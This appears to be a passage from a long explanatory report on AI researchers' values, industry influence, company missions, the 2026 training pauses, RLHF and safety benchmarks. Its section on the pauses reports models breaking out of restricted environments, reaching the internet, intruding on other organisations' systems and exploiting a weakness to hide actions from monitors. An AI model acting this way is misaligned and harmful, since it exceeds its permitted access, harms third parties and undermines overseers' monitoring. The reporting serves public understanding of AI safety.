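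Wording can change such answers greatly. In the same survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the same chance of automating every occupation at 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see how both estimates could be right, and AI Impacts says it isn't clear why they differ so much. Answers about extinction seem more stable. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that three of the four versions of that question in 2023 had a median answer of 5 percent, and the other had 10 percent. But all four versions mentioned extinction or something like it, so their agreement can't show how often researchers would think of it unprompted.

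### What worries researchers most?

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked the question without suggesting an answer. They object to treating researchers as experts who can give a numerical estimate for an unprecedented event, because they think this conceals researchers' uncertainty and disagreement. In the summer of 2024 the team, based at University College London (UCL), invited 99,516 authors with recent online preprints. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, about 4.3 percent of those invited. Over three-quarters of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and 81 percent were men.

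O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, allowing up to three for each answer. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6 percent), followed by other misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 percent). Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe such as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the focus of "AI safety" on long-term, speculative risks.

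Existential risk ranks low partly because of how the researchers divided the answers into categories. They counted several related worries separately: alignment and control (4.0 percent), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0 percent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 percent) and loss of human agency (1.0 percent). Together with existential risk, these come to 12 percent at most, slightly more than malicious use. Some of these answers may have had nothing to do with catastrophe, so 12 percent would overestimate worry about extinction.

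The UCL and AI Impacts results are compatible even without this adjustment. A person can think there is a 10 percent chance of disaster in the distant future and still worry most about fraud today, especially if she can name only one concern. A forecast also doesn't show what someone wants. Two researchers may both estimate 10 percent, and one may resign because of it while the other joins a company hoping to reduce the risk.

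Many researchers see great benefits in AI as well as risks. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, 40.9 percent saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2 percent of the public. In the UCL survey, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. In a separate survey of the British public, the figures were 57 and 28 percent. Researchers and the public nevertheless chose the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

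Researchers may be optimistic because they know more about the technology or because they have built careers on it, and neither survey can separate the two explanations. Self-interest seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because respondents did not support everything that would help the industry. Only about a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images, and a majority thought the technology industry had too much influence on research priorities. Asked how governments should change their funding, respondents were much more enthusiastic about healthcare and education than about military AI, which is some evidence that they value human benefit when they have to choose between uses.

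### Would researchers slow down?

Surveys can measure values more directly by asking what researchers want to happen. In the UCL survey, as reported by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29 percent agreed. Disagreeing is a weak form of opposition to speed, because someone who disagrees may want only a little more testing. Those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to want fast development, but also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent, against 1 percent of those who didn't).

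More than half of the AI researchers in a later survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (work on the most capable models), according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). This does not show a rise from 40 percent, because a university researcher may want to slow work on a few companies' largest models while her own work goes ahead as fast as possible.

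AAAI surveyed its community about the aims of AI research and published the results in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, about 20 percent were students, 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, who cite the survey, 77 percent prioritized designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over directly pursuing AGI, while 23 percent preferred to pursue AGI directly.

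Of the survey's results, this one bears most directly on the field's goals, but it has limitations as evidence. The two shares add up to 100 percent, so respondents who wanted to reach AGI safely apparently had to pick one side. Few people would say they prefer an unacceptable risk, and respondents could each decide how much risk was "acceptable". The 77 percent may also come from far fewer than 475 people, since respondents chose which subjects to answer questions about. Just over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on robots and other embodied systems. Most of the published percentages on ethics and safety are consistent with 160 respondents (49.38 percent, for example, is 79 out of 160).

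### Why the papers and the surveys differ

Hardly any of the highly cited papers mention a possible harm, yet only 1.4 percent of the written answers in the UCL survey say that nothing about AI worries the respondent. Some of the difference must come from timing, because the papers are from 2019 or earlier, and by 2024 hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots and the dangers of AI were in the news every week. Some also comes from the format, because the survey asked about worries, while conferences did not ask researchers to discuss harms in their papers until at least 2020.

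Another possible explanation is that some researchers think harm begins with the user, and so see no reason to discuss it in a paper about a method. Nearly a quarter of the answers concerned what other people do with AI, including criminals, careless users and those who trust it too much. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a division of labour in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its uses. But two-thirds of their respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the effects. Perhaps many of them were thinking of companies rather than the researchers whose training methods those companies adopt.

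One of AAAI's respondents, evidently a teacher, complained that students "graduate and do exactly the opposite of what the world needs". Those students may well have shared their teacher's values but taken the jobs that were available.

Researchers could measure how far papers misrepresent their authors' values by annotating a set of recent papers, as Birhane and colleagues did, and then asking the authors why they chose the project and what they would have worked on if reviewers and employers had left the choice to them. If most authors whose papers mention no use for the work had one in mind, and could describe how the work would lead to it, the omission would reflect a habit of writing. If they had to invent a use on the spot, the papers would have been a fair guide to their values.

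## Who sets the goals, and what happens when they conflict?

AI researchers need salaries, data and computing power, and whoever supplies these has a large say in what they study. For decades universities and companies divided the work between them. A few companies have begun to erase that division because they have more data and computing power and attract more of the skilled people, according to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*.

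### Money, computing power and people

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured this change in a 2023 article in *Science*, which MIT Sloan summarises. In 2004, 21 percent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry, and by 2020 almost 70 percent did. Companies built 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. Across 20 benchmarks, companies had the leading model, alone or with a university, 62 percent of the time before 2017 and 91 percent of the time from 2020.

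Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to spending. In 2021 the US government's civilian agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since it covers only one government but companies everywhere, and much of the companies' money probably went to things other than research. But university researchers did run short of chips. Their demand for AI chips on Canada's public computing platform grew 25-fold from 2013, and the platform could meet only a fifth of it. Training a large model also requires engineers who can divide the work among many chips and deal with the ones that fail, and few university groups employ such engineers.

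These shortages affect which questions researchers ask. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study that found company researchers tend to specialise in methods that need a lot of data and computing power, at the expense of other methods, work on ethics and applications such as health. Their choices spread because papers with company authors receive about twice as many citations as others, according to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023). Companies may simply hire people whose work would have attracted citations anyway, however. Companies also do much of the basic research. In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and companies put it into products almost immediately. Ahmed and colleagues place such work in Pasteur's quadrant, and conclude that companies that dominate applied AI can also steer basic research.

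More recent figures show companies further ahead in building models, but not in publishing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a hand-picked list of 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them, universities made one, and the two together made five. Universities still wrote 68 percent of the 2024 AI papers with a known affiliation, and companies wrote 11 percent. Companies produced 19 of the 100 most cited papers from 2022 but only six of the 100 from 2024. The count of six must exclude papers written jointly with universities, because Google alone contributed to seven.

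Companies may be publishing less of what they know. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without the code used to train them, so outsiders can't repeat the training or check many claims about safety. Hiring, however, has shifted a little toward universities. Stanford HAI reports that 63 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024. The number entering industry hardly changed after 2022 (from 280 to 288), while the number staying in universities rose from 79 to 145.

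Companies depend on other people's money too. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27 percent of that served paying customers, according to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság. The other $6.5 billion or so went on training, research, free users and other costs. A company in this position has to persuade investors that its research will be profitable, or find products that will fund it. When OpenAI launched Sora, a social media feed of AI-generated videos, in 2025, its head Sam Altman said that such products were needed to "make some money" for its work on AGI. *OpenAI's descent into slop*, published by Transformer, warned that if the videos earned more than better models did, OpenAI would find it hard not to put the videos first.

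### What universities can still do

University researchers can work on ideas that no investor would pay for yet. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) argues that US federal money supported alternative approaches to AI long before anyone could tell which would succeed, and that it should do so again. The paper describes six candidates, including one that combines neural networks with logical reasoning and another that uses chips built somewhat like nerve tissue, which need much less power. Nearly all its authors work at universities and would gain from such funding, but the history supports their argument. For example, hidden Markov models came partly from people whom AI's main conference had turned away.

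A promising idea may not stay in universities for long. One of the six candidates is multi-agent AI, in which specialised systems divide a task between them. Jensen and colleagues contrasted it with the industry's single large models. Just over a year later, Anthropic used about 950 Claude agents in its search for enzymes.

Academics can also test companies' products without an employer who would prefer favorable results, as Buolamwini did with face-analysis programs. But they need access to the systems, and Anthropic doesn't share Claude's internal representations, so academics can't easily change them as Gurnee and colleagues did. Companies also see how millions of people use a product, and only they can afford the largest training runs. Not all useful work requires such a run, though. Stanford HAI describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, that matched xAI's Grok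 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because its training data was carefully selected.

### Missions and who can enforce them

Companies state their own goals in mission statements. OpenAI's is easy to follow over time because, as a non-profit, it had to describe its mission in every annual tax return. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, collected the wording:

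- 2016: OpenAI aims to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to make money. It wants to help the world build safe AI, spread the benefits widely and share its plans openly. (Its founding announcement of December 2015 had stated the main aim in the same words.)
- 2018: The promise to share its plans disappears.
- 2020: "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity".
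- 2021: The aim is now to build "general-purpose artificial intelligence". OpenAI no longer offers to help the world build safe AI, and says it will "develop and responsibly deploy" safe AI itself.
- 2022: The AI is to benefit humanity "safely".
- 2024: One sentence remains, which says the mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

The 2021 version moved the replication aim to the front and added the innovation goal with the word "deploy". Fortune (2026) links the removal of "safely" to OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, and says that every earlier filing contained the word. Willison's record shows it only in the 2022 and 2023 filings, although all the earlier ones promised "safe" technology. The last change may also mean less than it seems, because OpenAI had used nearly the same sentence in its public charter since 2018. The phrase about not needing to make money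 is harder to defend, because it stayed in the filings through 2023 even though OpenAI had set up a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money for computing power and staff.

The 2018 charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project and help it if that project shares OpenAI's values, cares about safety and comes close to building AGI first. Keeping this promise would require a major sacrifice, but OpenAI decides whether a project qualifies, and the charter gives nobody else the right to enforce the promise.

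Willison notes that the wording in the tax returns has more legal force because the tax authority can use it to judge whether an organisation still deserves its exemption. This applies only to OpenAI's non-profit, not to the business it controls, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law, which governs both companies, requires their directors to balance profit against the stated purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, not people harmed by the company's AI, and in a listed company they need about $2 million in shares. Google DeepMind says it wants to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit, and Meta promises "personal superintelligence" for everyone,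 but Meta and DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, are ordinary companies whose directors don't have this duty.

Competition can weaken safety practices that the law does not require. In April 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI now gave testers days to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it kept safety a priority by using automated tools and testing nearly finished models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, pointed out that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do.

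In autumn 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, as Transformer explains. This makes a company's own promises enforceable, but the company still writes them and can change them. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on computing every half hour in early 2026. The European Union's AI Act sets its own requirements, including risk assessments for the most advanced models, and allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue.

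### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or postponed work on their most capable models. The trouble began in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several models with reduced safeguards could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI, the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared equipment, reached the internet and got into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

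On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might be capable enough at cyberattacks to reach the Critical level in its safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and had still not started it when the account was published on 18 August. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did the work on Astra that already met new security requirements. OpenAI says the changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

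In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its strongest models, then used teams of AI agents to attack its defences. The agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. It resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

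That puts the start on Sunday, 20 September. The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов*, which follows NBC News, says that OpenAI decided on the pause hours after disclosing, on a Friday, that agents had misbehaved on US government websites. OpenAI may have stopped the affected work first and the rest some days later.

Outsiders couldn't confirm that it was safe to resume training. In a pilot review, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but they said they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

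Anthropic acted later and without an incident to prompt it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company's head, Dario Amodei, announced that it had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large amount of data. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that Anthropic had planned to start in November, so the delay is at least six weeks, and that Amodei said he would extend it if security had not improved enough. It also reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller experiments continued and would make up some of the lost time.

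These decisions are some evidence that the companies will put safety ahead of speed for a few weeks. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But OpenAI's models had just broken into other people's computers, so it also had commercial and legal reasons to stop. Anthropic's delay is a better test because nothing had forced it, though its motives are also hard to separate. Világgazdaság points out that a company can improve its finances by slowing down if it spends most of its computing budget on things other than paying customers. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose 16 percent on the day of the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, since a broker recommended the shares and they entered a major index on the same day.

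None of these pauses lasted long enough to show whether either company would give up its lead for safety.

### What governments want

Governments could settle such conflicts by law, but they have several aims themselves. The US order that created the Genesis Mission names technological leadership among its purposes. The Insider reports that in September 2026 President Trump dismissed calls for limits, saying their supporters wanted to stop America's progress because it was well ahead of China. In the same week he agreed with President Xi Jinping to exchange information about AI risks. According to *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026), his administration also planned to vet the most capable models before their wide release. A government that wants both to lead in AI and to vet new models will sometimes have to choose between the two.

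Under its first article, the EU's AI Act aims both to encourage people to adopt trustworthy AI and to protect their health, safety and rights, and these purposes can also conflict. Britain called its approach "pro-innovation" and, as of 2025, left safety largely to the companies. China's 2017 national plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Stanford HAI finds that China already leads in AI papers, citations and patents, but the United States produced 50 notable models in 2025 to China's 30, so officials in either country can cite a measure on which their country trails.

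### Why a careful company might still race

A developer may want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone. Suppose that two companies, A and B, can each take time over safety or hurry. Each number is the value of a result to one company, counting both profit and the risk of disaster.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A hurries | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

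If B is careful, A gets 4 by hurrying and 3 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets 1 by hurrying and 0 by being careful. A does better by hurrying either way, and B faces the same choice, so both hurry and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each company would gain by breaking its promise even if it trusted the other. A 2-point penalty for hurrying would solve it by reducing the 4 to 2 and the 1 to −1, so that being careful is better whatever the other company does.

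These numbers may be wrong, however. A company that hurries could suffer from its own accident, so hurrying while the other is careful might be worth only 2. Each company would then prefer to be careful as long as the other is. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, A can expect 3*p* from being careful and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from hurrying, so being careful is better if *p* is more than one half. In this version the companies mainly need a way to check on each other, and a penalty matters less.

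In August Siegler compared the industry to racing drivers under a caution flag, and noted that the developers had slowed down without a formal agreement. This fits the second version better than the first, but only for short pauses. Both companies still asked for common rules. According to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the same article, OpenAI argued that without such rules careful developers would lose to reckless ones. The headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reflects the same worry about rivals, though a headline is weak evidence of what Meta was doing.

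Defenders of competition reply that it brings benefits sooner. If a future model would help find a treatment, patients lose something every month its developer waits. This is a serious objection to a years-long slowdown, but a six-week delay in training would matter little to a medicine that then needs years of clinical trials.

They also argue that a careful company should try to stay ahead. A developer with a six-month lead can spend four months on safety and still be first, whereas one that is level with its rivals has no time to spare. This works only if the leader uses its lead for safety. Every developer that considers itself more careful than the others can also make this argument, and if they all act on it, the race gets faster.

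### Handing AI research to AI

Developers' plans to automate their own research make a lead over competitors more valuable. A good coding model earns money and helps build its successor, which Transformer saw as an advantage of Anthropic's focus on code. If a new generation of models takes 24 weeks to build, a four-week lead is a sixth of a generation, but if automation cuts that time to six weeks, the same lead is two-thirds of a generation.

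In his announcement of 30 November, Amodei proposed a US law to slow this process. For an initial period of about 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. For the first 14 days after training any model, the developer could not use it for any research meant to increase capabilities. Safety work would be exempt from these limits. If the longer wait kept generations at least 90 days apart, a four-week lead would be at most about a third of a generation. He also wants risk assessments before each training run, outside assessors working inside the companies, and an authority that can ban a dangerous model.

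OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. It wants a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise in steps as safety methods improved. A developer would have to show that it could control the risks of the next level before moving up to it. One measure it suggests is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It uses the same average of −ln *p* as the Centaur scores, with pieces of text in place of people's choices:

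perplexity = e^(average of −ln *p*)

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their models hard to compare. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to do so, but it doesn't say what role governments should play or what should happen to a company that breaks the rules.

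Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that would mainly burden their competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts it, because companies usually capture their regulators slowly and out of sight, while the public is watching the AI debate closely and mostly distrusts the industry. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposes a slowdown, and he has a financial interest too, since fewer new models would mean fewer chip orders.

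The companies can't agree among themselves to slow down without legal risk, because such an agreement between competitors may break antitrust law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. Amodei would apply the new rules only to companies at or near the frontier, and would let the regulator decide which companies those are.

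## Does safety research compete with capability research?

When Anthropic moved engineers from improving its models to making them safe, the two kinds of work were competing for the same people. They don't always compete. Capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, can affect safety research in four ways:

- The same work can serve both. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra handles dangerous requests more safely than the model before it and also refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI could have improved either result by making the model more or less cautious, but the other would probably have got worse.
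- One can make the other possible. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents that can do research to find ways of making other models less deceptive.
- They can compete for resources. OpenAI monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers have it use software tools, at "significant compute cost", and chips that are busy with monitoring can't train a better model. The training pauses of 2026 cost research time too.
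- A gain in one can cost the other. In 2022 OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the model became worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. Safety can lose as well: OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Competition for resources is probably a minor problem for the field as a whole. If about 2 percent of AI papers concern safety, researchers could double that share by replacing about one in fifty of the other papers with safety papers. Competition matters more inside a company where only a few people know how to run the largest training jobs.

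### How training from human feedback works

Much of the argument has been about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers who wanted to make AI safe did much of the early work on it, and companies then used it in very successful products. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer more easily than define one, so it partly avoids Russell's problem that nobody can write down everything they want.

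GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which isn't the same as helping someone. It might continue a question with more questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, changed this in four steps:

1. Demonstrations: a team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
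2. Comparisons: for about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several answers from best to worst.
3. Reward model: a second model learned from the rankings to give each answer a score, *r*. The difference between two scores represents the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

   P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. In the fourth step, reinforcement learning, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored the answers. An algorithm then changed the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept it close to the model from step 1, because otherwise it might have drifted towards odd answers that the reward model overrated.

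They called the resulting models InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of a small version to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. These 2022 results suggested that a developer could gain more from a modest amount of human judgement than from making the model far larger.

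InstructGPT was also safer in some respects. On tasks that required it to use only the text in the prompt, such as summarising, it made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but did no better on two tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues note that they aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves. The method rewards answers that people approve of, so a wrong answer that looks right can score well.

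The losses in reading and translation are an example of an "alignment tax", the loss of capability that comes from training a model to do what people intend. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing in more training on the kind of text GPT-3 originally learned from, and the contractors liked the answers as much as before. A trade-off between safety and capability may therefore disappear when someone finds a better method.

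### Safer models or better products?

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI to make AI safer. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he argued that researchers have to try basic solutions before they can make much progress on harder problems, such as supervising a system whose work people can't judge. He thought RLHF hadn't yet mattered much commercially, since imitating good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought companies would have adopted it anyway when they needed it. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

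ChatGPT had been out for two months when Oliver Habryka replied under the post that RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had added the equivalent of $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano thought people liked ChatGPT because it was easy to access and made for conversation, and because the underlying model had improved since GPT-3. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made his $10 billion 2 to 5 percent of the total, a share Christiano could accept. Neither had a way to measure how much ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward, but Christiano guessed one to four weeks and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen.

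OpenAI's own experiment offers some evidence that imitation worked less well. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only on demonstrations about 73 percent of the time. This favours Habryka, although it doesn't show how much better the answers were, and more demonstrations might have narrowed the gap. Habryka also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved aggressively towards users in February 2023. An outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

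The physicist Michael Nielsen extended the criticism to practical alignment work in general. His *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) argued that such work makes AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments, and so speeds up its development. Without it, ChatGPT might have behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release in 2016, and far fewer people would have taken AI seriously. He compared alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, since nobody would build nuclear bombs that went off at random.

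RLHF could improve safety and make products viable, because customers and safety researchers both want a model that makes fewer things up. The dispute is mainly about timing. If companies would soon have developed the method anyway, Christiano deserves less blame for speeding up AI but also less credit for making it safer. He thought an early start was still worthwhile because researchers could begin sooner on harder problems. He also thought that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face more abrupt progress. But he conceded that most of the follow-up methods hadn't worked well on models like GPT-3, so researchers could have waited, which considerably weakens the case for starting early.

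### Which safety scores follow capability?

If a more capable model also gives safer answers, a company can train a larger model and advertise the result as safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) define the term as presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. To find out how easily this could happen, they checked whether models that scored well on capability also scored well on safety.

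To do this, they first needed a single capability score for each model. They took 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark's results to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. For 26 chat models, this combination captured about 71 percent of the variation in all 12 benchmarks.

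An invented example with four models and two capability tests, maths and reading, shows how the method works. Because the tests are positively correlated and on a common scale, they get equal weights of about 0.71. Model A scored 1.34 standard deviations below average in maths and 0.53 below in reading, so its capability score is 0.71 × (−1.34 − 0.53), or about −1.3.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
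|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | −1.3 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 50 | −1.1 | 50 | 90 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 0.3 | 45 | 40 |
| D | 80 | 100 | 2.1 | 70 | 70 |

(A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards.) Ren and colleagues compared capability with safety by Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the models. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then

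ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

The order for truthfulness is the same as for capability except that B and C are swapped, so the sum of *d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. For jailbreak resistance, the sum is 10 and ρ is 0. A company could therefore expect a more capable model to look more truthful without any work on truthfulness, but it couldn't expect the model to resist jailbreaks better.

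Ren and colleagues found that about half of the real safety benchmarks closely followed capability. They scored every test so that higher meant safer:

| What the test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
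| Giving the kind of answers people prefer in conversation | 0.79 |
| Treating groups alike in decisions such as scholarships | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 |

More capable models were better at recognising what is ethical, but they did not behave more ethically in the adventure games. They also knew more about biological weapons, which is unsurprising because such knowledge is itself a capability.

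Small changes to a measure can matter a great deal. A model is well calibrated if it is right 90 percent of the time when it is 90 percent confident. The Brier score, one measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while root mean square calibration error, another measure, had a correlation of only 0.20. Lower Brier scores are better. In its simplest form, the score is the squared calibration error plus *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often the model is right. A model that is 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time scores 0.09, while one that is 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time scores 0.24, although both are perfectly calibrated. A company that reported only Brier scores could present a gain in accuracy as a gain in calibration.

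A benchmark may measure something relevant to safety even if its scores correlate highly with capability. People benefit from a more truthful model even if it became truthful by becoming more capable. The correlation suggests only that this improvement may come without special effort, so safety researchers might do more good elsewhere. Capability may not even have caused the improvement, because the companies with the most capable models may also have spent the most on safety training. And since Ren and colleagues compared different models, their results don't show what a particular technique does to one model. Ouyang and colleagues made InstructGPT more truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size, which is an improvement even if truthfulness correlates with capability across models.

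A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues say, because a test that gave random scores would also have a correlation near zero. With 26 independent models, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond about ±0.39 one time in 20, and these models weren't fully independent because several came from the same developers. The 0.33 correlation for treating groups alike could therefore reflect no relation or a fairly strong one. The results also describe models available by 2024, and Ren and colleagues recommend repeating such checks as training methods change.

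### Can AI agents do safety research?

Chen and colleagues compared each model before and after training, so they could see what a technique had changed. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small model that anyone can download. Each agent repeated the same cycle:

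1. It read a survey of earlier research and the results of the other agents, then chose a method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results, so that it couldn't change its explanation afterwards.
3. A separate AI monitor checked the code. The agent couldn't use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five safety tests.

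Each test measured the share of the gap to a perfect score that training closed. A rise from 40 to 70 percent closes half the gap, since (70 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, grade-school maths or following instructions.

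On all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on a safety test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and improved behaviour in most of the simulated conversations run by an auditing program. This is good evidence that AI can speed up some safety research without a large alignment tax, though untested abilities may have suffered.

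The comparison with people is less informative. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems, and gave them up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people couldn't test an idea and revise it, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people then refine them. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea.

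In an early study, an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. The agent brought the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. However, the unfinished model had already had some alignment training, and the agent had spent 60 hours trying to improve this particular score.

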